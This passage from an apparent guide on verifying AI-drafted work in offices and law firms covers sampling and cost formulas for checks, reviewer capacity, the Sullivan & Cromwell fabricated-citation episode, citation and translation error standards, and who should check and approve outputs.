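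In this example, the software's miss rate of only 2 per cent accounts for most of the missing documents because the excluded pile is so large. The same can happen in an office that lets most of its work through unchecked.

The court treats recall of 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or merely repeat what the review had already found. If many important documents remain, the review continues and the party repeats the test. An office that samples its unchecked letters should likewise assess how serious the errors are as well as count them, because one wrongly refused benefit matters more than three misspelt street names.

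The protocol also applies to parties that use no software. They sample 2,500 of the documents that human reviewers rejected, so the court did not assume that people miss less than machines.

### When the formula should yield

The formula works poorly for rare, catastrophic errors. Suppose one benefits letter in a million leads to a loss of £3 million. A check that catches 80 per cent of such errors is worth £2.40 a letter, so it isn't worth making if it costs £5. But if the true rate is one in 100,000, the check is worth £24. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the office would have to check about 300,000 letters perfectly, which is 25 years of output, and find no such error. The office therefore has to guess the rate, which makes the formula's result a guess too. The formula also treats one loss of £3 million as equal to 7,500 losses of £400, although the single loss might close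 the office. The institution should check every output in which such an error could occur, and it can limit the cost by putting those outputs in a separate category.

A legal duty to check each item also overrides the formula. The American drug rules on batch records, for example, bind a firm even if its last thousand reviews found no problems. The formula may still help the firm decide how much checking to do beyond what the law requires.

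The decision is hardest when other people bear the loss. If the benefits office counted only its own cost of sending a corrected letter, say £20, the check would be worth 32 pence and the office would never make it. Counting the recipient's loss corrects that mistake, but the office would still be weighing the £5 it saves on each unchecked letter against the risk that someone loses a month's rent, when that person never agreed to the risk and gets none of the savings.

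One remedy is to limit how many faulty letters may reach people, whatever the checks cost. Suppose the limit is 5 in every 1,000. At an error rate of 1 per cent, full checking is not worthwhile under the formula, but without checks 10 faulty letters in every 1,000 go out. To reduce that to an average of 5, the office must check at least 625 of every 1,000 letters. The head of the institution should set the limit, rather than the person who does the sums, because it is a judgement about fairness.

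### Counting the hours

A checking plan can be reasonable for each letter and still require more hours than the staff have. The next table uses invented minutes to estimate the checking time for the planning office from the previous section.

| Output | Per year | Minutes per check | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report: zoning rules quoted | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Staff report: facts about the site | 40 | 45 | 30 |
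| Staff report: reasons for the recommendation | 40 | 240 | 160 |
| Conditions attached to a building permit | 300 | 20 | 100 |
| Public notice of a hearing | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Email about what someone may build | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Summary of public comments | 25 | 120 | 50 |
| Letter listing what an application lacks | 1,200 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | | | 535 |

Three planners can each spare three hours a week for 44 weeks a year, which gives 396 hours. The office is short by 139 hours, about a quarter of what it needs. The shortfall will be larger than average in the busiest month, so the office should repeat the calculation for that month.

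Sampling reduces the total time spent checking but requires keeping some time in reserve. The benefits office needs 10 hours a month to check a sample of 100 letters, but if the error rate in the sample jumps, it needs 100 hours the next month to check every letter. It can't do that if it has already committed the other 90 hours to different work.

### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that ran short of reviewers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer completed with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it goes into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using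 AI at different times, so the researchers could compare how each developer's output changed with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months.

By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that growth may have had causes other than AI, and the study's main estimate of the gain from AI is a factor of 1.46. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

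The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written code, which was about as likely to get a human review as other code by the same author in the same month.

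He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers did not spend disproportionately more effort fixing bugs after submitting AI-written code. Perhaps many of the reviews that no longer happened would have taken more effort than they saved, which would be consistent with the formula. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and the review trends come from simple before-and-after comparisons at one company with unusually generous AI budgets.

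The effect on waiting times is clearer. Delays grew during 2025 and then fell because the company let more of its work skip human review, partly through automatic approval. Reviewers had not become faster. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the growth. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to plan reviewing capacity along with output.

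### When the hours run short

The planning office can hold outputs back until someone has time to check them. This maintains the standard and shows the shortage of checking time to managers, who might otherwise doubt it. But with a shortfall of 139 hours a year, the queue after one year would take more than four months to clear, even if no new work arrived. Holding back suits outputs that do less harm late than wrong, so it suits a permit condition better than a hearing notice with a legal deadline. The office could also draft less with AI, though managers who have paid for the tool seldom welcome this.

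The organisation can add checkers. A fourth planner with three hours a week would supply 132 hours and almost close the gap, provided the planner can already do the work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that training started during a shortage helps only later, while existing skills fade without practice. In their example, new training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10 per cent of their skill in each period, so the organisation must start with 37 per cent more skill than it needs.

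An organisation may also add the wrong kind of checker. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 59.8 per cent more submissions in 2025 than in 2024 and more than doubled its list of reviewers. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 31.9 per cent, so each had more papers to handle. A planning office could likewise hire clerks to compare letters with checklists and still have nobody to rework a rezoning recommendation.

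Changing the category rules openly means deciding which outputs will get less checking and writing that down. The office should compare how much loss an hour of checking prevents in each category. If checking permit conditions prevents £360 of loss an hour and checking letters about missing documents prevents £24 (both figures invented), the office should stop checking every letter before it reduces checks on permit conditions. Checking a sample of 300 of the 1,200 letters would save 90 hours. The approver must agree to the change, since more errors will get through.

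Thinning the checks means spending less time on each output. It can be the right choice, though tired staff will also do it by default if nobody decides how outputs should be checked. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that the first minutes of a check catch the obvious errors and that deeper ones take more and more work to find. Suppose the benefits office has only 50 hours a month to check its 1,000 letters, at the original error rate of 2 per cent. Full checks on half of them would save £700 a month after costs. A three-minute check on all 1,000 would save £1,900 if it caught 55 per cent of faulty letters, but would lose £100 if it caught only 30 per cent.

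The office can't know which it has until it writes down the shorter check as a new check and measures its detection rate. When staff shorten the old check without telling anyone, the records still show 1,000 checked letters and managers still assume that 80 per cent of the faulty ones are caught. The approvals without comment in He and colleagues' study are ambiguous in the same way.

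## Writing the standard that a check must meet

Staff can shorten a check without breaking any rule if nobody has written down what the check must establish. Many institutions require only that work be accurate, and in April 2026 an American law firm had to explain to a judge why such a requirement had not been enough.

### A motion with invented citations

On 18 April Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to Judge Martin Glenn of the US Bankruptcy Court in New York to apologise for an emergency motion it had filed nine days earlier on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained AI hallucinations, the firm's term for made-up citations, misquoted authorities and sources that don't exist.

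The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and tracked who had done so. The modules taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check independently whatever they received from an AI program, "for both substantive and non-substantive accuracy". The firm also had general policies on reviewing legal citations.

According to the letter, the lawyers did not follow the AI policy. The citation review then missed the AI fabrications, as well as other errors that seem to be wholly or partly human. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter and took responsibility, learned of them a week after the filing.

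No wording would have stopped lawyers who ignored the AI policy. The citation review is more instructive because it apparently took place and the motion still got through. The rules that Dietderich quoted to the judge require accuracy, but they don't specify what a lawyer must compare a citation with or what counts as a pass. The firm may have had more detailed instructions that he didn't quote. Under rules like these, as under Georgia Tech's policy, a reviewer could look up only the case names and still report having checked the citations.

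The firm attached a schedule of corrections, and press accounts of its size differ. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* (Global Legal Post) reported several inaccurate citations in the motion, while *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Canadian Lawyer) reported dozens of corrections across multiple documents. The schedule has 42 entries, 21 for the motion and 21 for five other filings, and some entries correct several things. The firm does not believe that AI caused the errors in the other filings. For the motion, it did not separate AI errors from the lawyers' own.

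The table sorts some of the corrections by the check that would have caught them.

| Type of error | Example from the schedule | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | A supporting declaration dated a case to June 2021, although its number, 24-16067, shows that it began in 2024 | Find the case in the court's records and compare every part of the citation |
| Wrong page | The firm changed the page references to one decision, *BYJU's Alpha*, in four paragraphs of the motion | Open the cited page and find the passage |
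| Wrong quotation | The motion quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as permitting relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without notice to the other side; the firm deleted the clause | Search the section for the quoted words |
| Source does not support the claim | The same declaration stated that section 1517(d) of the Code "ordinarily" imposes a 14-day delay; in the corrected version, Bankruptcy Rule 6004(h) "may" impose one | Read the section beside the sentence |

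Many of the other corrections, as Canadian Lawyer noted, concern page references or descriptions of what a court decided. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that Boies Schiller had also alerted the court to a cited case that did not exist. Searching for each case by name should have exposed that one, but would have missed most of the other errors.

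Both errors in the declaration were probably human, but the same checks would have caught them. That is a good reason to write the standard for every citation in a filing, not only those that came from AI. A reviewer may also have no way to tell which citations came from AI.

### The ladder of checks

A standard has to state how many questions the checker must ask about each claim. In rough order of the skill they require, the checker confirms that:

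1. the source exists
2. it contains the words quoted from it
3. it supports the claim
4. it is still current
5. nothing that matters is missing
6. the reasoning holds.

A clerk can confirm that a source exists if the standard requires the name, number, court and date to all match the same case. A model can attach a real case name to another case's number, and a search for the name alone would miss the error. Confirming existence is also only a minimal check. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute found that a California attorney had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

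To check a quotation, the clerk needs the full text of the source, since a summary may repeat the same mistake. The omitted words need as much attention as the quoted ones, because an ellipsis can replace an "unless" clause that reverses the meaning of the sentence.

To decide whether a source supports a claim, the checker has to compare how strongly each is worded. A judge who read in the declaration that the Code "ordinarily" imposes a delay would expect one as a matter of course, while "may" is much weaker. The checker also has to identify whose view the passage expresses. Judgments often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, so a brief can quote a judgment word for word and still attribute to the court the opposite of what it decided.

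To find out whether a source is still current, a checker has to look for a later judgment, an amendment or a new edition, because reading the source more carefully will not reveal one. The standard must therefore specify where to look for these.

Few outputs need all six questions. A hearing notice from the planning office contains no argument, so its checker can stop after confirming that nothing is missing. The reasons for a rezoning recommendation need all six. An institution can show which checks an output needs by writing "up to and including: it is still current" in a row of its specification.

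### Why omissions need a different starting point

Checking each sentence in a draft won't reveal what the draft omits, so the checker has to start from the source material, as with the regulations in the Purolea case.

Translators routinely check a translation against the original. The international standard on editing machine translation (ISO, 2017) defines revision as examining the translation against the original text. Someone who reads only the translation may find it fluent and complete even though the machine skipped a paragraph.

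When the source material is too long to read in full, the checker can sample it. Suppose the planning office's summary of 400 public comments leaves out the 30 that mention flooding. If the checker picks 40 comments at random and looks for the point of each one in the summary, the sample has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that mentions flooding. If the checker instead traces 40 statements from the summary back to the comments, all 40 may be correct, and the check will not reveal the omission. Sampling the comments can still miss a rare concern, since one that only three people raised has about a 27 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

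For a legal brief, nobody has collected the source material, so the checker must search for decisions on the point, list those that a judge would expect to see, and then look for each one in the brief. The checker should do the search before reading the argument, because someone who has just read the brief will probably search with its terms and find the cases it cites.

No search can prove that nothing is missing, but the standard can specify what the search must cover, such as every decision on the point in the past ten years by this court and the courts above it. The checker then has a definite requirement to meet or miss, and a colleague can repeat the search.

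### How a sound citation can carry a wrong argument

A hypothetical brief asks a court to freeze a company's bank account without warning the company. It cites a real decision in which a court did that. The brief quotes the decision exactly, the decision supports the rule that courts may freeze accounts without notice, no later court has overruled it, and the brief omits no contrary decision.

The court in that decision acted because the owner had already moved half the money abroad. In the new case, nobody has moved anything. The brief states the rule accurately but omits the condition that made it apply, so it would pass every check except the one on reasoning.

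A useful instruction for this check is to write down, for each decision that the argument depends on, the facts that decided it and where the court record shows the same facts in this case. The checker of the invented brief would be unable to say where the record shows them. This is a better standard than "the argument is sound", because two competent lawyers can disagree about an argument and a losing argument is not necessarily an error. It doesn't catch every fault in reasoning, but it gives the checker a specific comparison that a brief can fail, so the result doesn't rest on a general impression.

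### What translators tolerate

A standard must also specify how many errors may remain. Most institutions leave this out, perhaps because nobody wants to sign a standard that permits mistakes. Translation companies have had to be more explicit because their clients buy machine translation for very different purposes and pay different prices to have it corrected.

ISO 18587, the standard for post-editing, distinguishes two levels at which a person can correct a machine translation. Full post-editing should produce a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing should produce one that is "merely comprehensible". The choice depends on the purpose of the text and the client's requirements. A company that wants to know whether a foreign patent concerns its product may need only light post-editing, but it would want full post-editing for a contract.

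The standard's requirements apply to full post-editing, and an annex describes light post-editing. The standard also sets requirements for the editor's competence and qualifications, since a person who reads only one of the two languages cannot compare the translation with the source. It sets none for the translation system, because ISO considered that such systems change too quickly.

The 2017 edition is still the one to cite. In *ISO 18587*, an article for the Association of Translation Companies (ATC), Crossley expected a revised edition in October 2026, but DIN (2026), the German standards body, is collecting comments on a draft until 11 November. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output", which includes language model output. According to Crossley, the revision keeps the two levels and gives more weight to the customer's requirements and to risk.

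A client and a translator could still disagree about whether a text is comparable to human work. They need to count errors to settle the disagreement.

### Working out an error score

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a widely used system for scoring translations by the type and severity of their errors. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out the version that the MQM Council, the group that maintains the system, published that April. It has four levels of severity:

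- A neutral error costs 0 points. It covers changes that are a matter of preference and faults that aren't the translator's.
- A minor error costs 1 point and has a limited effect on how usable or reliable the text is.
- A major error costs 5 points and seriously affects the text's use, for example by changing its meaning.
- A critical error costs 25 points. It makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm.

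Suppose an evaluator reads a 2,000-word AI translation of a guide for tenants. The evaluator marks the errors, adds up their points, and converts the total to points per 1,000 words.

| Severity | Errors found | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Major | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Critical | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 15 |

The guide's 15 points in 2,000 words come to 7.5 per 1,000. In one example from Lommel and colleagues, the client accepts 10 points per 1,000 words, which allows either ten minor errors or two major ones, so the guide would pass. It would fail for a legal translation client who accepts only 5. A third client, who needs technical help that users write for each other, accepts 28.

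The system can also present the result as a mark out of 100. If the client sets the pass mark at 90 and accepts up to 10 points per 1,000 words, each point takes off one mark and the guide scores 92.5. If the client accepts only 5 points, each takes off two marks and the guide scores 85. Results are easier to compare across different kinds of text this way, because the pass mark is always 90.

Clients can also give some types of error more weight. In the worked example in *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an online MQM tutorial, two major errors of a double-weighted type account for 20 of the 30 points. If errors of meaning had double weight in the tenants' guide, its two major errors would add 20 points instead of 10. The guide would then have 12.5 points per 1,000 words and fail even the more lenient test.

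ISO 5060, first published in February 2024 (ISO, 2024), gives guidance on scoring human translations, post-edited translations and raw machine output by error type and penalty points. Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* lists its seven error categories, including accuracy, terminology and style. Under this guidance, the client and the translation company define what counts as critical, according to ATC's *What is ISO 5060 2024*.

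The arithmetic doesn't determine the pass mark. *Preliminary Stage*, another part of the MQM tutorial, explains that an error may be critical in one project and minor in another. It doesn't cover how to set a pass mark, but it says that a good one predicts what experts would say about the translation. Transius, a translation research centre in Geneva, similarly ties penalty points per 1,000 words to the quality that international institutions expect of legal translations. An office could apply the same test on a small scale by having experienced staff sort thirty past documents into those they would have released and those they wouldn't. Someone else would score the documents, and the office would look for the mark that best separates the two groups.

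### Error budgets and zero tolerance

An error budget such as 10 points per 1,000 words lets good work compensate for bad. This is reasonable for clumsy phrases but dangerous for serious errors. Suppose a 5,000-word translation of a medicine leaflet is perfect except for a dose ten times too high. The critical error adds 25 penalty points, or 5 per 1,000 words, so the translation passes even the legal client's test. Many scoring systems therefore fail a text automatically for a single critical error.

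Zero tolerance has the opposite weakness if it covers trivial errors. If a brief has 40 citations, each with a 2 per cent chance of a slip in the page number or punctuation, about 55 per cent of briefs will contain a slip. A rule that rejects all these briefs will soon lead reviewers to correct slips without reporting them, or to stop looking. If each citation has a 0.1 per cent chance of being invented, only about 4 per cent of briefs will contain an invented one, which is few enough for the firm to stop every brief in which a reviewer finds one.

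The schedule that Sullivan & Cromwell sent to the judge lists both substantive and non-substantive errors. One entry changes the capitalization of "foreign debtors" in a quotation. Another deletes the clause about section 1519(b), which the motion had used to justify emergency relief without notice. A demand for "substantive and non-substantive accuracy" covers both errors but does not help a hurried lawyer decide which to look for first.

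Whoever finds an error, such as a wrong page number, should correct it even if the work is within its error budget. According to the tutorial, a linguist whose only aim is to fix a text can edit it without scoring it. The score is useful for deciding what to do next, such as whether to accept the rest of a supplier's work, return the draft or have someone check it again more closely.

A proportional error budget allows seven times as many errors in seven pages as in one. *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* (Gladkoff, Han and Gasova, 2025) quotes a large institutional client that found its evaluators disagreed with this. They would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation and a seven-page sample for three or four, rather than seven.

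Gladkoff and colleagues then asked quality managers at three large organisations to say, from experience and without calculating, how many minor errors they would accept in texts of 1 to 20 pages. At all three, the number rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The researchers describe this with the formula E(*x*) = *a* ln(1 + *bx*), where E is the number of errors allowed, *x* is the length of the text, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to two tolerances chosen by the client. If a client accepts 5 errors in 1,000 words and 10 in 3,000, the formula allows 15 in 7,000 words, whereas a proportional rule based on the first figure would allow 35.

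The study is small, and it measures what managers find acceptable rather than how much harm errors do. The curve probably suits a report that people read from beginning to end, where repeated mistakes make them doubt the whole. It suits a directory of clinics less well, because each patient uses one entry, and a wrong telephone number does the same harm whether the directory has ten pages or a hundred. For texts like that, an institution should set the budget per entry.

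Lommel and colleagues consider a sample of less than about 250 words too small to measure the quality of a longer text, and they report that the score becomes fairly stable only above 3,400 words. Many office letters are shorter than 250 words. An office can check and correct a whole letter, but it should pool dozens of letters before using a score to judge the model that drafted them.

### Signs of a bad standard

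Some standards are so loose that nobody can fail them. If a policy says that "the reviewer shall consider whether the output is appropriate", any reviewer who considers it has complied. A manager can find such wording by taking a document with a known fault and asking which words of the standard it breaks and what a reviewer who passed it must have failed to do. A court motion that cites an invented case clearly breaks a standard that requires only accuracy, but the manager can't tell from that standard what the reviewer failed to do.

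A standard that nearly every output fails is no better, because managers end up routinely waiving it. Such a standard usually comes from a list of everything that could be wrong, and it tolerates none of it.

Disagreement between checkers is another warning sign. An office can test for it by giving two people the same ten pages and comparing the errors they mark. Counting how often they both pass or both fail a page is misleading when most pages pass, because two people who each passed 90 per cent of pages at random would agree on 82 per cent of them.

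The office should instead show each checker the errors that only the other one marked. A checker who says they missed an error needs more time or training, since the standard is clear. If the checker says they saw it and thought it was fine, the standard is unclear, and the office should settle the point and add the example to the text.

Some of these disagreements will remain however the standard is worded. Lommel and colleagues report that qualified linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how severe it is. They attribute this to the ambiguity of language rather than to poor evaluators. Training reduces disagreement, and evaluators agree more about long samples than about single sentences.

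Other disagreements arise because the standard lacks a rule that could be stated in one sentence. Suppose a 2,000-word translation uses the same wrong term twenty times. An evaluator who counts twenty minor errors gets 10 points per 1,000 words, while one who counts a single repeated error gets 0.5. If the limit is 5, only the second would pass the text. ISO 5060 has clauses on counting repeated errors and resolving disputes, and an institution that scores its own documents needs both.

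### A standard for the citations in a court brief

The standard below is invented. It covers all the citations in a brief, whoever or whatever drafted them.

| What the checker confirms | Compared with | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The court's own records, or the full decision in Westlaw or Lexis (the main American legal databases) | Name, court, number and date all match |
| The page is right | The cited page | The passage is on it |
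| The quotation is exact | The full decision, or the official text of the statute or rule | Every word matches, and the brief marks every cut and change |
| The source supports the claim | The passage and the paragraphs around it | The checker can copy out words that express the court's own view and are at least as strong as the claim |
| The source is current | A citator, which lists later decisions about a case; for statutes and rules, the text in force on the day of filing | No court has overturned the point, and the brief uses the text in force |
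| Nothing that matters is missing | The checker's own list of decisions on the point by this court and the courts above it, made before reading the argument | The brief deals with every decision on the list that goes against it |
| The reasoning holds | The facts in the court record | For each decision that the argument depends on, the record shows the same deciding facts or the brief explains the difference |

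Checkers may not rely on an answer or summary from an AI model, including a model built into a legal database. They also may not rely on a news report, the preview text in a search result, or another brief. Even a brief that a colleague has already filed may contain citations that never had this check.

Errors in page numbers, capitalization and punctuation count as slips. The checker corrects them all, and if there are more than three, a different person checks every page reference and quotation again. Any other failure holds up the brief until someone corrects it. If lawyers disagree about the reasoning, the approver decides.

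An invented source also suggests that somebody used AI output without looking at it, so the firm then rechecks the whole brief and everything else it has filed in the case. Sullivan & Cromwell re-reviewed all its filings in the Prince case, but only after its opponents had found the errors.

A brief should leave out any citation that nobody has time to check. If checking a citation takes eight minutes and a lawyer has four hours left to check an emergency motion, the motion can have at most thirty citations. Removing a citation weakens the brief less than lawyers tend to fear. When the firm deleted the clause about section 1519(b), the paragraph's argument for urgency still held.

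## Deciding who checks and who answers for the result

A standard for citations has no effect until a particular person has to apply it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in a federal court in California, a large law firm received research that contained AI errors and used it in a brief. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the firm "failed to check the validity of the research sent to them". After the court raised concerns, the lawyers submitted a revised brief that still had about half a dozen AI errors, and they did not mention AI.

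The sender may have expected the firm to check the research, while the firm may have thought the sender had already checked it. A specification should prevent both assumptions by naming the person responsible for each step.

### Four roles

Every row of a specification involves four roles: the checker, the approver, the author who used the AI, and the owner of the specification, who writes the rules and changes them when they stop working. One person may fill more than one role. The table suggests the minimum each role needs.

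| Role | Competence | Access to sources | Time | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Can tell when the model has misunderstood the task | Has every source the draft relies on and passes them all on | Enough to read the whole draft before handing it over | May do the work without AI |
| Checker | Can make every comparison in the row | Opens the originals, not the author's extracts | The minutes the row allows, within working hours | May hold the output until someone corrects it |
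| Approver | Knows what an error would do to the people outside | Can open the check record and any source | Gets the output early enough to send it back | May stop the release, even if a deadline passes |
| Owner | Knows the work and how its checks tend to fail | Sees check records and complaints from every unit | Regular hours for revising the rules | May move an output to a stricter category or suspend the use of AI for it |

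The power to refuse is the easiest of these to leave out. Suppose a junior planner finds a wrong height limit in her manager's report an hour before it is due at the council. If the manager can overrule her, she will probably mention the error once and let it go. The row should require the report to wait until someone corrects the figure, or until the approver has read her objection and still approves the release in writing.

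The roles also determine who has to explain a failure. If the checker skipped a comparison, the checker has to explain why, and the approver has to explain why the record didn't show it. If everyone followed the row and a harmful error still got out, the row was inadequate and the specification's owner answers for it. If nobody owns the specification, the blame for an inadequate row will tend to fall on whoever signed, and the row will stay unchanged.

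The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) recommends that law firms consider creating a similar post, an AI compliance coordinator, who would vet tools, keep logs of AI use and answer questions from staff. An owner needs somewhat more authority, because a coordinator who can only answer questions can't make anyone change a rule.

Small organisations can't give each role to a different person. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held in 2023 with 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The people who used the tools were often also responsible for what clients received. Drafting was rarely the hard part. They spent most of their effort making drafts defensible before sending them to clients, known in the paper as release work, and one worker could do this alone. AI models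 have changed a great deal since 2023, but a two-person firm still has too few people to assign each role separately. One person can keep the roles apart by finishing the draft, later comparing it with the sources, and only then deciding whether to send it.

AI agents create the opposite difficulty, because an output may have no obvious author. The Alabama guidance describes an agent that detects a new case file, drafts a response, emails it to the client and enters the filing deadline in the calendar without a lawyer's involvement. The specification should still name an author for such work, most sensibly the person in charge of the file. Review also needs to happen before the agent acts, because an approver can't stop an email the client has already received. The Alabama State Bar tells lawyers not to use agents on client matters without a documented point at which a person does this review.

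### How far the checker should be from the author

Structural engineers have for decades chosen who checks a design according to the category of work. CG 300, the UK standard for approving the design of bridges and other highway structures, has four check categories, from 0 for the simplest structures to 3 for the most complex. The 2002 edition of EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, recommends three design supervision levels based on the consequences of a collapse. The designer of a greenhouse might check their own work, while a different organisation would check the design of a grandstand.

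The table sets the two standards side by side. The last column is invented, and applies the same idea to the planning office.

| Who checks | CG 300 | EN 1990 | Planning office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Not enough for any category | Level 1 | Background notes and meeting notes |
| Someone else, possibly from the same team | Categories 0 and 1 | Level 2 | Permit conditions and hearing notices |
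| A separate team in the same organisation | Category 2 | Level 2 | Reasons for a rezoning recommendation |
| A different organisation | Category 3 | Level 3 | The same reasons, when the city owns the land |

In both standards, the level of checking depends on the structure, regardless of the engineer's reputation. Under CG 300, the designer proposes the category, but the approving authority must agree to it. This helps protect against the under-scoring that happens when people rate their own work.

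Even a checker from another firm can repeat the author's mistake if they start from the author's calculations. The specification should therefore also state what the checker sees first. For a rezoning recommendation, the planning office could give a second planner the facts and the zoning rules, and withhold the draft until that planner has written down a recommendation. This adds no work, since the second planner has to work out a recommendation anyway. The check would lose most of its independence if the second planner asked the same AI model that wrote the draft.

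Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to check the results of remote biometric identification, for example when software matches a face in a crowd with a face on a list. The organisation using the software may not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which could exempt many of the most likely users. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for this class of system.

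The Article's requirements are nearly the same as those in the table of roles, since "authority" is close to the power to refuse. An institution that adopts the rule should define "separately", for example by requiring each person to record a decision before seeing the other's.

### The author or a second person

Authors have advantages as checkers. They know what they asked the model for, which source looked doubtful, and what the applicant said on the telephone, so they don't need to spend twenty minutes reading the file. They also have somewhat fresh eyes for AI-drafted text, because they didn't write the sentences.

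But the draft depends on the author's assumptions. Suppose a planner tells the model that a lot is in a zone for detached houses, when it is actually in the next zone. The model drafts permit conditions for detached houses, and she confirms that they all match the rules for that zone. Repeating this check would not reveal the error, but a colleague who started by looking up the address would find it in a minute.

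The colleague can also introduce errors. If the applicant agreed at a meeting to move the driveway, and only the author was there, the colleague may "correct" a condition that was right. A short handover note helps prevent this. It should list facts that aren't in the file but leave out the author's reasons for thinking the draft is correct, since those would pass on the assumptions the colleague is there to question.

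Whether a second person's check is worth the cost depends on the stakes. In an invented example, the author's own check costs £5 and catches half of all faulty outputs, while a colleague's check costs £15 and catches 80 per cent. If an uncaught error costs £400, the colleague is the better choice only when more than about 8 per cent of outputs are faulty. If an uncaught error costs £5,000, that threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent. An office could reasonably let authors check their own routine emails but require a colleague to check permit conditions.

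### What the responsible person may delegate

Lawyers remain responsible for work they delegate. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies this old principle to generative AI. In court proceedings, lawyers must review AI output before they submit it. Robinson and colleagues explain that this review includes checking citations and correcting errors of fact and law.

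Under the Alabama guidance, AI is treated as a non-lawyer assistant, and the supervising lawyer is responsible for its mistakes. Lawyers should review an AI draft as they would a first-year associate's first draft, and they must apply their own legal judgment rather than confirm that the text looks right. A second lawyer or a senior paralegal should review AI-assisted briefs before filing. The guidance allows staff to use AI, but they may never submit its output without a lawyer's review, and nobody may leave legal judgment, negotiation or strategy to the AI.

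California's courts have gone further on one point. LexPlug's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P. Case Brief* summarises the rule in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025) as a duty "to personally read and verify" every legal authority that a filing cites. The law firm WSHB says that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. According to the Daily Journal, the court fined him $10,000 and reported him to the state bar. Two months later, in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), another division of the same court cited *Noland* when it ordered a lawyer to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

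Under the Alabama guidance alone, a firm might let a paralegal open the cited cases and have the lawyer review the brief with the paralegal's notes. The *Noland* rule requires the lawyer to read the cases personally, so the paralegal's work is an additional check. A firm that files in California should therefore include the lawyer's reading hours in the row.

The rule covers papers filed in court. For other outputs an institution has more choice, and it can usually delegate any comparison to someone competent to make it. The approver of a fee notice, for example, doesn't need to look up each amount again. But the approver must personally decide whether to release the notice, including when it has a known error.

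Penalizing the person responsible for an error doesn't undo the harm to others. In *Ibach v. Stewart*, another case with invented authorities, the Alabama Supreme Court imposed more than $17,000 in sanctions and dismissed the appeal, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama’s New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026). The client therefore lost the appeal because of the lawyer's failure. In *Noland*, the court found no evidence that the client had known about the fabrications and decided her appeal on the merits, though she lost. An institution can discipline the person who approved a faulty benefits letter, but the recipient may still have missed a month's rent.

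The author's side also cannot count on the other side to find its errors. Sullivan & Cromwell's opponents found the invented citations in its motion, but the opposing lawyers in *Noland* missed the ones in their case, and LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reports that the court criticised them for it. It is still unclear how hard opponents have to look. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) asks whether diligence and competence require a lawyer to identify an opponent's misstatements and tell the court. The proposed opinion leaves the decision to report such errors to professional judgment and sets no fixed rule, according to Boleman (2026), in *Bar seeks comment on ethics opinion over AI-generated errors*. Someone who receives a permit or a fee notice has even less reason to look for mistakes.

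### A tutor who checked for a whole class

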